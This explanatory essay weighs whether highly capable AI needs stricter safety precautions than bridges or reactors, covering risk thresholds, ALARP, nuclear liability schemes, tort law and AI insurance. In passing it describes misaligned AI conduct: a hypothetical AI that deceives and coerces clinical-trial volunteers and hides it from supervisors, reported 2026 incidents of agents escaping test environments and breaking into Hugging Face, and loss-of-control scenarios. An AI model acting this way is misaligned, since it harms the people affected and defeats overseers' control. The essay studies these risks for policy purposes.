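# Why advanced AI might warrant more safety precautions than ordinary engineering

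## The claim, its terms and how ordinary engineering sets a safety level

Over many decades, custom, regulation and the threat of lawsuits have set the safety levels for bridges, aircraft and nuclear reactors. Some AI researchers argue that highly capable AI, meaning AI that can outperform humans in all or almost all domains, should meet a stricter standard, because one failure could harm a large part of humanity. A person can accept this claim without thinking that disaster is probable.

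Jacob Steinhardt made an early and clear version of the argument in "Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems", an essay he published on his blog in 2015 while a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford. He asks whether AI merits the engineering care that people give to a bridge, and whether it merits more.

He answers yes to both, but the bridge question is easier. Anyone who puts a machine to work among people should check that it won't hurt them, and that includes software that learns from data. Six years later, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), which Steinhardt co-wrote, made the same case at length. It argued that safety should be a leading research priority, as it is for other powerful technologies, because companies were already deploying machine-learning systems where mistakes can have serious consequences.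 It sorted the work into four problems: making systems withstand hazards, spotting hazards, steering what the systems do, and reducing the hazards of deployment. A reader can accept all of this without believing in a global catastrophe.

Taking more care with AI than with a bridge is harder to justify. In Steinhardt's view, only risks of damage on a global scale justify precautions beyond ordinary engineering, a rule referred to below as the global-catastrophe bar. If an AI product could injure a few people, its maker knows beforehand that it would face legal liability, and so has a reason to take care before anyone is hurt. Society needs no special measures for AI in such cases.

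Steinhardt then offers five candidates that might clear it. The first is cyber-attacks. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), an overview by the American charity evaluator GiveWell, adds that these grow more dangerous as ordinary physical equipment goes online. The second is autonomous weapons, which choose and attack their targets without a human decision. The third is mis-optimization, in which a capable system effectively pursues an objective slightly different from the one its designers wanted. GiveWell retells Nick Bostrom's example of a factory-management AI that perfectly understands its instructions to make as many paperclips as possible and converts the Earth into paperclips. The fourth is unemployment, which follows if machines displace workers faster than new work becomes available to them. The fifth is opaque systems, which do important work in ways their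 users can't follow. GiveWell cites the Flash Crash of 2010, in which delegated trading had consequences that nobody anticipated. It also quotes Steinhardt's long-term worry that humans might become unable to understand such systems or intervene in them, which could result in "a loss of sovereignty" if the systems come to run governments or economies.

Steinhardt adds that several unlikely risks can make a substantial total, and that AI is hard to control for reasons of its own.

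### The argument in steps

The essay is informal. Laid out as premises and a conclusion, its argument looks roughly like this:

1. Custom, regulation and liability produce enough care where the harm from a failure stays limited, because the responsible party can pay for it and everyone else can learn from it.
2. They do not produce enough care where a failure could do damage on a global scale.
3. So only risks of damage on a global scale justify precautions beyond ordinary engineering.
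4. Highly capable AI could do damage on a global scale, by at least one route.
5. The probability that it will, over all the routes together, is too high to accept given the size of the loss.
6. The methods by which engineers normally show that a product is safe enough cannot show that this probability is low.
7. Extra precautions would reduce the probability or the damage, and the reduction would be worth its cost.
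8. Therefore highly capable AI merits more precaution than ordinary engineering provides.

A reader can reject any one of these premises and keep the others. An economist might accept that AI could cause a global catastrophe but reject premise 7, arguing that delay also harms people. A safety engineer might doubt premise 6 and say that existing methods need only some adaptation.

The word "only" in premise 3 makes the global-catastrophe bar a necessary condition for special treatment, but not a sufficient one. Many things could do damage on a global scale but are so unlikely to do so that no sensible government would spend money on them. The argument therefore also needs premises 5 and 7, which are about numbers, while the rest of the argument is mostly about kinds of harm. Anyone who moves directly from "AI could cause a global catastrophe" to "AI needs exceptional precautions" skips these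 two premises, which are the hardest to establish.

Premises 1 and 2 also leave a wide range of harms between them uncovered. A burst dam can kill tens of thousands of people and cause damage many times greater than its owner could pay for, without being a global event. Liability seems to work poorly there too, but Steinhardt's threshold gives no reason for extra care. Lowering the threshold to "harm greater than the responsible party could pay for" would fix this. The case for precaution would then be easier to make but less specific to AI, since dams and chemical works would also qualify.

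The conclusion is also ambiguous about which kind of engineering AI is being compared with. It could mean that advanced AI warrants more precautions than a bridge, which is a modest claim because nuclear reactors already get more than bridges do. It could also mean that AI warrants more precautions than any existing industry takes. The premises support this stronger claim only if even the nuclear and aviation safety regimes would be inadequate for AI, so assessing it requires knowing what those regimes contain.

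### What counts as a global catastrophe

Safety engineers define risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) adopts this definition from the international standards bodies. ISO 31000, the general standard for managing risk in organisations, instead defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, so a chance of unexpected profit also counts as a risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) prefers the safety definition for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day) because protecting people is the priority there. The argument for extra precaution also needs the safety definition.

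The simplest way to combine likelihood and severity is to multiply them, which gives the expected loss. A 1 in 100 chance of 100 deaths and a 1 in 10 million chance of 10 million deaths both have an expected loss of one death. It doesn't follow that people should regard the two as equally bad.

A global catastrophic risk is, loosely, a risk of serious harm to a large fraction of humanity. Definitions differ widely in how much harm they require. Steinhardt's test is whether a large fraction of the population would feel the effects "in a material way", which sets no minimum number of deaths. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, who edited the 2008 volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, considered 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage too little and 10 million deaths or $10 trillion enough, but left the range in between vague. The US Congress gave no number in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management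 Act of 2022, which refers to events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Forecasters need a question that someone can later score, so the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament on existential risk defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of humanity (about 800 million people today) within five years.

These thresholds differ enormously. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed tens of millions of people, a few per cent of everyone alive, which is well above Bostrom and Ćirković's threshold but below the forecasters'. A deep worldwide recession would meet Steinhardt's threshold, because most households would notice it, even if it killed nobody directly.

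Existential risk is narrower in one respect, because it covers only threats of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. (Congress used the term for extinction alone.) People usually describe existential risks as a subclass of global catastrophic risks, which is true if "serious harm" includes harms other than death, but not under the forecasters' marker, which counts deaths. A world in which everyone survives under permanent rule by machines, or by a tyrant whom machines keep in power, would be an existential catastrophe without an unusual number of deaths.

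The table compares Steinhardt's five candidates with these definitions. The entries are judgements about the worst plausible form of each risk, not about how probable that form is.

| Candidate risk | Large fraction affected materially (Steinhardt) | 10 million deaths or $10 trillion (Bostrom and Ćirković) | Civilization set back globally (2022 Act) | 10% of humanity dead (forecasters) | Existential |
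|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attacks | Yes | Yes, more easily in money than in deaths | Yes, if power and payments stay down for long | Only through famine or war that follows | Only through war |
| Autonomous weapons | Yes | Yes, in a major war | Yes | Only in a war larger than any so far | Only by escalation |
| Mis-optimization | Yes, even in mild forms | Yes | Yes | Yes, if people lose control of the system | Yes, on the same condition |
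| Unemployment | Yes | Yes, in money | Doubtful | No | No |
| Opaque systems | Yes | Yes, in money | Yes | Doubtful | Yes, if control is lost for good |

All five meet Steinhardt's own definition. Only mis-optimization meets every definition without another disaster contributing, and it does so only if the system is powerful enough to resist correction. In 2015, GiveWell said this would require an AI that has a very broad scope, can plan in many domains, acts as an agent (choosing actions by their expected consequences) and gains a large advantage over people from its intelligence. GiveWell called the timing highly uncertain.

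Autonomous weapons such as drone swarms could kill a great many people, but so can artillery, and they would presumably kill a tenth of humanity only by leading to nuclear war. Dario Amodei, who now heads the AI company Anthropic and who advised on the GiveWell overview, pointed to a related danger that does not require such weapons. Advanced AI might improve or automate a country's whole military strategy, and a rival that saw this coming might no longer trust its own nuclear deterrent. He thought this might be among the most serious and least studied risks.

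Unemployment is the weakest example on the list. It could plausibly cost $10 trillion, less than a tenth of the world's yearly output, and would affect nearly everyone. But governments have long experience with it, can see it grow month by month, and can reverse course. GiveWell listed it among the "other potential concerns" that it had not examined closely. If mass unemployment counts as a global catastrophe, so does the Great Depression, yet few people conclude that the Depression's causes needed a stricter safety standard than a nuclear reactor.

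The plausibility of the premises therefore depends on the definition. On Steinhardt's broad wording, premise 4 (AI could do damage on a global scale) is nearly impossible to deny, but premise 2 becomes doubtful, because societies do cope with many harms that materially affect a large fraction of people. If the definition covers only extinction-sized harms, nobody thinks a lawsuit would deter or repair such a loss, but people dispute whether the loss is possible. The argument has to use one definition throughout, so it can't accept premise 4 with recessions in mind and premise 5 with extinction in mind. Bostrom and Ćirković's upper marker of ten million deaths is a reasonable intermediate threshold, because no court could compensate for that many deaths and events of that size have happened before.

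### How engineers decide that something is safe enough

A structural engineer designing a footbridge first estimates the densest crowd, strongest wind and heaviest snow the bridge will face in its lifetime. She then calculates the force on each part and chooses parts that can carry more than that. The safety factor is the ratio of the load a part can carry to the load it has to carry.

Safety factors vary widely between industries. An airframe must hold 1.5 times the greatest load that its designers expect in service, while European lift standards require a factor of at least 12 for the ropes of an ordinary passenger lift. The gap reflects costs and uncertainty about loads and wear, rather than how highly engineers in each industry value life. Extra weight is expensive in an aircraft, so manufacturers spend large sums on measuring loads and breaking test wings, which lets them accept a small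 margin. Lift ropes bend, wear and corrode, and thicker steel is cheap, so a large margin makes sense.

The dependence on knowledge shows up in the mathematics. Let a part have an average strength *R* and meet an average peak load *L*, and let each vary around its average in the usual bell-shaped way, independently of the other, with standard deviations *s* and *t*. The part fails when the load exceeds the strength. The distance between the averages, in units of their combined spread, is

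β = (*R* − *L*) / √(*s*² + *t*²),

and the probability of failure is the area under the bell curve more than β standard deviations below its middle. Engineers call β the reliability index. Take a strength of 200 with a spread of 20, and a load of 100 with a spread of 15. The safety factor, on the averages, is 2. The combined spread is 25, β is 4, and the part fails about once in 32,000 cases. Now suppose that the engineer knows the load less well and its true spread is 40. The safety factor is still 2. But β has fallen to about 2.2, and the part fails about once in 80 cases, some 400 times as often. A safety factor is therefore worth only as much as the engineer's knowledge of the load and the strength.

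Modern codes set explicit targets for the reliability index, β. EN 1990, the basis of European structural design, recommends higher values where a collapse would do more harm. Over a fifty-year life, the recommended minimum is 3.3 for a greenhouse or a barn that people seldom enter (a failure probability of about 1 in 2,000), 3.8 for houses and offices (about 1 in 14,000), and 4.3 for a building such as a concert hall (about 1 in 120,000). Engineers treat these figures as notional because most real collapses come from blunders that the formula leaves out. The figures still matter for Steinhardt's argument, because ordinary engineering already demands more safety where more people could die. It has no single safety level that AI could exceed, and one can read the case for stricter AI standards as an extension of existing practice.

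Many hazards have no load and strength to compare. A chemical plant or a reactor can fail in hundreds of ways, and regulators decide directly how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues describe several kinds of rule. One is a risk threshold, a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. In aviation, the limit for a failure that prevents a safe landing is one in a billion per flight-hour. A regulator may instead require the best available technology, or ask whether the people at risk have consented. Ziosi and colleagues add a principle from European transport regulation that a new system must introduce no more risk than the best existing one. They also mention simpler goals, such as that no single failure may cause a death.

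British law relies on a further rule, that a risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The rule comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner who died when the side of an underground road gave way. Lord Justice Asquith said that the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to remove it. The test favours safety, because the owner may leave the risk in place only if the sacrifice is *grossly* disproportionate to the gain.

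An invented example shows how ALARP favours safety. A thousand people live near a plant, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance a year of dying in an accident there. A new filter would cut that to 1 in 50,000 and last twenty years, preventing 0.6 deaths on average. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the gain is £1.2 million. A filter costing £3 million would therefore fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under ALARP, if "grossly" means more than three times the gain, the limit is £3.6 million and the owner has to buy the filter. If it cost £30 million, the owner could decline. The law doesn't set the multiple, and British guidance has used figures from about 2, for low risks to the public, to 10 for high ones.

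ALARP alone would allow a very dangerous plant to run if every improvement were ruinously expensive, and would keep owners of very safe plants busy with trivial improvements. Regulators therefore combine it with two thresholds. The idea goes back to the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a reactor on the English coast. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace-safety regulator, publish guidelines on how much risk to workers and the public is tolerable, and HSE (1988) did so. The result is a scheme of three bands. For a member of the public near a nuclear site:

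- a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable, whatever the benefits;
- between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 a year the risk is tolerable, provided that the operator has made it ALARP;
- below 1 in 1,000,000 a year it is broadly acceptable, and the regulator will not normally press for more.

For comparison, road accidents kill roughly 1 person in 40,000 each year in Great Britain, which would fall in the middle band.

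Koessler and colleagues give both limits "per plant-year", and Ziosi and colleagues follow them, but the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now supervises British nuclear sites, uses plain years. In ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), the two figures are yearly chances of death for one person off the site, from accidents anywhere on it. If the limit applied to each plant separately, a family living beside four reactors could face four times the risk of a family living beside one, and both sites would comply.

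The limits are also less strict than the word "unacceptable" suggests. The regulator calls the upper figure a Basic Safety Level and the lower one a Basic Safety Objective. Risktec's *The new safety assessment principles*, a consultancy's account of an earlier revision, explains that "Level" deliberately replaced "Limit". Apart from limits set by law, the numbers became targets, and an operator may exceed even the upper one with an extremely robust ALARP case. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, the draft of a new edition, takes the same approach. Its principles are mostly guidance, and a designer cannot use them alone as a standard. The operator's licence, however, is binding. An Act of 1965 requires a licence to run a nuclear installation, and the regulator can attach conditions to it.

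In addition to the overall targets, ONR sets more detailed ones that link the size of an accident to its frequency. These apply to "design basis" faults, the accidents that a plant's designers must provide for. If a fault is likely to start more often than once in 1,000 years, the radiation dose to anyone off the site should stay under 1 millisievert, which is less than people in Britain receive in an average year from natural sources. For faults that start between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 years, the figure is 10 millisieverts, and for rarer faults it is 100. The designers therefore have to know how often each of these faults will occur and how much radiation will reach people off the site.

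### What these methods presuppose

All of this works because engineers know certain things about bridges and reactors, most basically how bad the worst case can be. A collapsing bridge kills at most the people on it and under it. A reactor holds a known quantity of fuel, and engineers can calculate how far its contents might travel. The nuclear bands implicitly rely on such a bound, since they limit the risk to *one person* but not the number of people who could die together. An event with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance each year of killing everybody on Earth would give each person a yearly risk exactly on the edge of the broadly acceptable band. Nobody who designed the bands had such an event in mind or needed to, because no reactor can cause it. If premise 4 is right, the bands cannot be applied unchanged to highly capable AI.

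Engineers also rely on a record of failures. Koessler and colleagues list historical data, models and expert judgement as sources for estimating likelihood, and in mature industries engineers can check the models and judgement against the data. Nuclear power has had few serious accidents to count, but pumps, valves and diesel generators fail often enough for engineers to know their failure rates and combine them into an estimate for the whole plant. The European transport principle of "no more risk than the best existing system" also needs a record, because no one can apply it without knowing how risky the existing system is. For AI, Ziosi and colleagues find that developers choose different baselines for such comparisons, including human performance, their own previous model and a competitor's model. They warn that if each new system need only be about as risky as the last one, the total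 risk can gradually rise without anyone noticing.

The remaining presupposition is that engineers can measure what safety depends on. GiveWell argued in 2015 that a bridge's safety depends on a few well-understood properties in a limited range of circumstances, whereas it is unclear how anyone would establish the safety of a highly capable agent that acts in a great many. The yield strength of steel, for example, does not change from day to day. Safety standards assume a limited range of circumstances, since they ask the maker to state the intended use before anyone assesses the risk, but general-purpose AI has no single intended use. Ziosi and colleagues report that methods for anticipating its misuse remain immature, partly because what a system can do depends on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. Developers have mostly responded by measuring capabilities and treating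 them as a stand-in for risk. Capabilities are related to risk, but measuring them is no substitute for knowing the conditions in which a system will be used.

It is open to dispute how much this implies for premise 6. Safety engineers study more than the strength of materials. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) draws on hazard analysis and systems safety, which were developed for large processes with many interacting parts, and proposes them as a guide to analysing even the existential risks of AI. Engineers in those fields look at how an organisation detects trouble, how its safeguards might fail together and who has the authority to stop the work, and they can do so before anyone has a failure rate for the machine. These methods can make a dangerous system safer, but they don't supply the number a regulator would need to compare AI with bands such as 1 in 10,000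 or 1 in 1,000,000 a year.

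## Why liability covers ordinary harm but not a global catastrophe

Steinhardt was content to leave ordinary AI accidents to liability. A firm that must pay for the harm it causes will spend on precautions until the next dollar saves less than a dollar of expected damages. Judge Learned Hand made this calculation into a legal test in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose and sank in New York Harbor. On his test, a party is negligent if it leaves out a precaution whose burden *B* is less than the probability *P* of the accident times the loss *L*:

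*B* < *P* × *L*.

Most precautions make an accident less likely without ruling it out, and *P* is then the amount by which the probability falls.

For example, a company might run delivery robots on public pavements. Each year it faces a 10% risk of an accident that would do $1 million of harm. It can add three precautions, in the order shown in the table.

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Risk afterwards | Expected damages saved | Saving to a company worth only $200,000 |
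|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better brakes | $20,000 | 4% | $60,000 | $12,000 |
| More sensors | $15,000 | 2% | $20,000 | $4,000 |
| A human escort | $40,000 | 1% | $10,000 | $2,000 |

A company that could pay the $1 million would buy the brakes and the sensors but not the escort. The escort costs more than it saves, so a court applying Hand's test would not blame the company for doing without it.

### When the harm exceeds what the firm owns

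The economist Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) models what happens when a company can't pay for the harm it causes. A party that spends *x* on care has an accident with probability *p*(*x*), which falls as *x* rises, and the accident does harm *h*. The best level of care for society minimises the total *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. But a party can't pay more than its assets, *y*. If *y* is less than *h* and the party is strictly liable, meaning that it must pay whether or not it was careless, it minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* and spends too little on care. Lawyers call such a party judgment-proof. In Shavell's illustration, someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000.

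The last column of the table shows the effect. For a robot company worth $200,000, even the brakes cost more than they save, so the company buys nothing. Shavell proves in general that below some level of assets, strict liability produces no care at all. It also leaves firms too willing to take up a dangerous activity.

Liability for negligence works somewhat better than strict liability, because a careful firm owes nothing. In the robot example, strict liability gives the company reason to take both worthwhile precautions only if it is worth at least $750,000. Under the negligence rule, $375,000 is enough, because spending $35,000 on brakes and sensors frees the company from liability. That advantage depends on a court knowing which precautions were worth taking.

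A much larger firm, worth $1 trillion, might run a 0.1% risk each year of killing 80 million people, about 1% of humanity. US agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million when they weigh safety rules. At that value, the loss would be $800 trillion, and the expected harm would be $800 billion a year. The firm can lose at most the $1 trillion it is worth, so its expected liability would be $1 billion a year, one eight-hundredth of the harm. A precaution that halved the risk for $10 billion a year would prevent $400 billion of expected harm a year but reduce the firm's expected liability by only $500 million, so a firm that considered only its liability would reject it.

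The value per life is an American figure, and many governments would use a lower one. At $1 million a life, the ratio falls from 800 to 80, but the firm would still spend $10 billion on the precaution to save itself $500 million.

Damages exceed what the firm can pay long before the harm is global. At $10 million a life, 100,000 deaths would use up the firm's entire $1 trillion. At ten million deaths, Bostrom and Ćirković's upper marker for a global catastrophe, the firm could pay only 1% of the damages.

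Firms respond to more than lawsuits. The directors presumably don't want to kill 80 million people, and they might be among the dead. But each director's chance of dying this way is about 1 in 100,000 a year, less than half the risk of dying on British roads, so self-interest adds little. Conscience may add more, but if people could rely on a firm's conscience, they wouldn't need liability law for small accidents either.

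In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) tested whether AI developers are judgment-proof against a liability of $20 billion, which he took to be about the most that any company can insure commercially. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon pass easily, with net assets in the hundreds of billions each. Start-ups looked more exposed because their assets were mostly software and staff, which creditors can't easily seize and sell. Trout counted Anthropic among them, at a value of about $60 billion. The company has since prepared a share offering that could be the largest to date, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Growth on that scale may let a developer pass Trout's test, but it could still pay only a small fraction of the damages for ten million deaths.

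### Failures that more money would not cure

Even a firm with unlimited money might never pay for a global catastrophe, because a claim needs somebody alive to bring it and a court able to enforce it. After human extinction there would be neither, so the expected liability for extinction is zero. The law professor Gabriel Weil adds that a lesser catastrophe could also leave the legal system unable to function. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he still defends tort liability, the legal duty to compensate for wrongful harm, as the main way to govern AI. He also argues, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible. If he is right, ordinary damages leave most of the expected harm undeterred.

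Claimants must also prove who caused the harm, usually by showing that the defendant more likely than not did so. Suppose that a terrorist designed a pathogen with the help of one of five companies' models, and that the evidence doesn't show which. Each company has a 20% chance of being responsible, so under the ordinary rule none of them pays. Courts have only rarely divided damages by market share in such cases. National Law Review's *Rogue AI* points to a similar difficulty in the 2026 incidents in which AI systems escaped their test environments, because the developer, the company running the evaluation and the customer may each control a different part of the system.

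Some causal chains are too indirect for any court to assign liability. Weil imagines that Meta publishes a model, Chinese labs learn from it and catch up, and the pressure leads OpenAI to rush out a system that causes harm. No court could plausibly hold Meta liable, even though its decision contributed to the harm.

Most of the people at risk have no contract with the developer. A business that buys an AI system can refuse a dangerous one or negotiate a promise of compensation, but someone who catches an engineered disease never had that choice. A product that hurts its buyers also loses sales. Trout therefore expects market pressure to support liability much better in product accidents than in catastrophes that harm outsiders. Many of those outsiders would live abroad. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries, especially the United States and China, would enforce each other's tort judgments,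 but he concedes that it may not be feasible.

Firms usually insure against losses too large to bear alone. Insurance works by pooling losses that strike different people at different times. An insurer of 10,000 houses, each with a 1% yearly chance of a fire costing $300,000, expects 100 fires and $30 million of claims a year. If the fires are independent, the number will rarely differ from 100 by more than 20 or 30, so premiums of $40 million will cover almost any year. If instead a single event with the same 1% yearly chance would burn all the houses, expected claims are still $30 million a year, but on average the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $3 billion in the other.

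A global catastrophe would hit policyholders at the same time and wreck the investments from which insurers pay claims. Trout puts the spare capital of all American property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion, while the loss in the example above was $800 trillion. He calls existential risks uninsurable on the commercial market.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil accepts that compensation can't deter a harm too large to compensate, and proposes making developers pay for the risk before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system does limited harm that could easily have been far worse, the court would add punitive damages equal to the expected cost of the catastrophe the developer risked.

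In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, $10 million in all. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average, an expected loss of $2 billion. It awards that $2 billion as punitive damages, split equally among the participants, so each receives $20 million as well as the $100,000.

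American law limits punitive damages in two ways. Courts award them only for malice or recklessness, which claimants could seldom prove after an AI accident. Courts also resist awards that are a large multiple of the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that few awards beyond a single-digit ratio would satisfy due process, and the ratio in Weil's example is 200 to 1. A state legislature could drop the malice requirement, but not the limit on ratios, which comes from the Constitution. Weil replies that some precedents support high multiples, and that punitive damages have always been meant to deter where compensation deters too little.

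A jury would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that didn't happen. Weil answers that any policy for reducing AI risk depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury has an advantage over a regulator because it has seen how the system failed. This is a fair reply, but a regulator can require a precaution without first calculating the probability of harm, while a jury has to set a specific amount of damages.

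The sum also has to allow for catastrophic risks that produce no warning. When a developer decides whether to deploy, its expected payment is $2 billion times the chance that a near miss occurs and comes to light. If that chance is one in ten, the expected payment is $200 million, a tenth of the expected harm, and the court would need to award $20 billion to restore the incentive. Weil concedes that the scheme works poorly where warning shots are unlikely.

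The judgment-proof problem returns with larger risks. For the trillion-dollar firm, one year's expected harm is $800 billion, so damages for a single near miss would take four-fifths of everything it owns. If only one such year in ten produced a near miss, the correct award would be $8 trillion, which the firm doesn't have. Weil's proposal would let liability deter much larger catastrophes than it can today, perhaps those costing up to a few trillion dollars at modest probabilities, but not those that kill tens of millions of people.

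Developers might also learn to prevent the near misses while leaving the catastrophe as likely as before, for instance by training a system not to lie about clinical trials. Weil agreed that this could happen in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He wants the award to depend heavily on how much the measures that prevent the small harm also reduce the risk of the large one, so the jury would have to estimate that too.

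### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear precedent

A judgment-proof firm has little reason to insure itself voluntarily. In Shavell's example, if a person with $30,000 buys $100,000 of liability cover, seven-tenths of the premium pays for losses that he would never have borne. Lawmakers could make insurance compulsory, but Shavell shows that the effect depends on whether the insurer can observe how careful the firm is. If the insurer can, it charges careful firms less, and they take the right precautions. If it can't, a fully insured firm has no financial reason to take any. Shavell imagines an electricity company worth $200 million that must hold a $1 billion policy for its nuclear plant. The company might skimp on training its operators because its premium would stay the same. Without the policy, it would at least risk losing its own $200 million.

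Underwriters can test an AI model on simulated tasks, count its errors, and check who has access to it. But neither they nor the developer can estimate the probability of a rare catastrophe from this information.

Trout is more hopeful. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), he argues that an insurer without accident statistics would have to model the causes of a disaster and send in inspectors. Because insurers would need to pool their money to offer such cover, a single body would hold the risk and could fund safety research without rivals taking the benefit. He also expects the developers who advance fastest to be those who most underestimate the danger. A premium would make them pay in advance, based on the insurer's estimate of the danger instead of their own. Trout works for an AI insurer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which may incline him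 to favor insurance but doesn't affect the logic of his argument.

The amount of insurance needed is a greater difficulty. A fair premium for the trillion-dollar firm's full risk would be $800 billion a year, so requiring full insurance would shut the firm down. That might be the right outcome, but a government that wanted it could ban the activity directly.

The United States met a version of this problem in the 1950s, when companies would not build nuclear reactors if one accident could bring claims beyond their resources. Congress answered with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped their liability and secured a fund to pay claims up to the cap. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, sets out the present arrangement:

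- Each reactor site carries $500 million of private insurance, for an average premium of about $1.5 million a year.
- If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total. A surcharge of 5% can follow.
- Beyond that, at a little over $16 billion, Congress must decide whether to provide further relief.

The shared pool gives every owner a stake in the safety of the others' plants. Trout describes the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects plants and shares what it learns. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive lost his job.

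The scheme has faced one serious test, the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Insurers paid evacuated families' living expenses within days and eventually spent about $71 million on claims and litigation. An accident as costly as the Fukushima disaster would exhaust the American fund. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of Fukushima at 21.5 trillion yen, then about $190 billion, which is about twelve times the size of the fund.

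Trout would give AI developers strict, exclusive and capped liability on this model. He defends the cap on the grounds that bankruptcy already limits what a firm pays. A cap set well above the firm's worth, with compulsory insurance up to it, would therefore raise the amount at stake. He doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and thinks it would only lead them to scale back their work. Anyone who takes premise 4 seriously might welcome that effect, because liability should lead people to do less of a dangerous activity as well as to take more care.

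Weil rejects the nuclear model for AI. He argues that regulators know how to make a reactor safe, so the public can bear the remaining risk. But he says nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, so developers or their insurers should bear all of the risk. He thinks the cap makes sense only if the purpose of liability is to compensate victims. The model would also be hard to apply in practice. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) expects disputes over what counts as an "AI incident", and the pool would have far fewer members than the nuclear one. With six developers, each would have to promise about $2.7 billion to match the nuclear fund, and about $33 billion to reach Trout's $200 billion.

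### What insurers and lawmakers did in 2025 and 2026

Insurers mostly moved to limit their exposure to AI claims. In 2025 Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that protect directors, professionals and trustees. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, released three optional exclusions for generative AI. Under the broadest, a business's general liability policy does not cover bodily injury, property damage or advertising injury arising from generative AI (Carrier Management, 2026). *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the insurance agents' association Big I, quotes the definition, which covers any trained system able to create "content or responses". Bloomberg Law reports that by mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for general liability policies in 49 states.

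Few policies so far seem to contain the AI exclusions that insurers have filed. Most AI losses fall under older policies that don't mention AI. The broker Aon puts this "silent" share at more than 90% of the AI risk that insurers carry, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times. Another broker, Marsh, told insurers that if they imposed exclusions, it would advise clients to go elsewhere. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) proposed government measures to build up the market, arguing that good insurance would speed the use of AI.

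Insurance for AI developers themselves remained limited. Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models. George Lewin-Smith, who heads the AI insurer Testudo, said the largest developers would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover, but it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Some people in the industry asked the federal government to backstop the losses, much as Congress did for nuclear reactors. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reported that Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers are able to cover. Anthropic's insurance had not fully covered even a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

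In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the London law firm Stewarts, concludes that the victim's cyber policy might well pay, since such policies cover unauthorised access regardless of who or what gains it. But the developer's professional cover generally requires a wrongful act by the developer, which is hard to identify if the software acted without instructions.

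The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to prove fault. The EU kept its revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and lets courts presume a defect or a causal link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Member states had until December 2026 to write it into national law. From January 2026, California barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. In the US Senate, a 2025 bill from Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley would have let people sue AI developers under product liability law, while one from Cynthia Lummis would have shielded developers from some suits in return for disclosure. These measures mostly help or hinder people with ordinary injuries, and none of them addresses what happens when a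 developer can't pay.

### The case for relying on liability

A defender of liability can admit that it fails for the largest catastrophes and still want it at the centre of AI policy, because it doesn't require any official to know the right level of safety. Under strict liability, a court measures harm that has already happened, and the developer, who knows most about the system, decides which precautions are worth their cost. A regulator has to write rules beforehand about a technology that the companies understand better, so some rules will be too strict and others too lax. Rules also tend to require existing methods. Weil argues that AI needs new ones, and that a developer who must pay for every accident has a reason to look for them.

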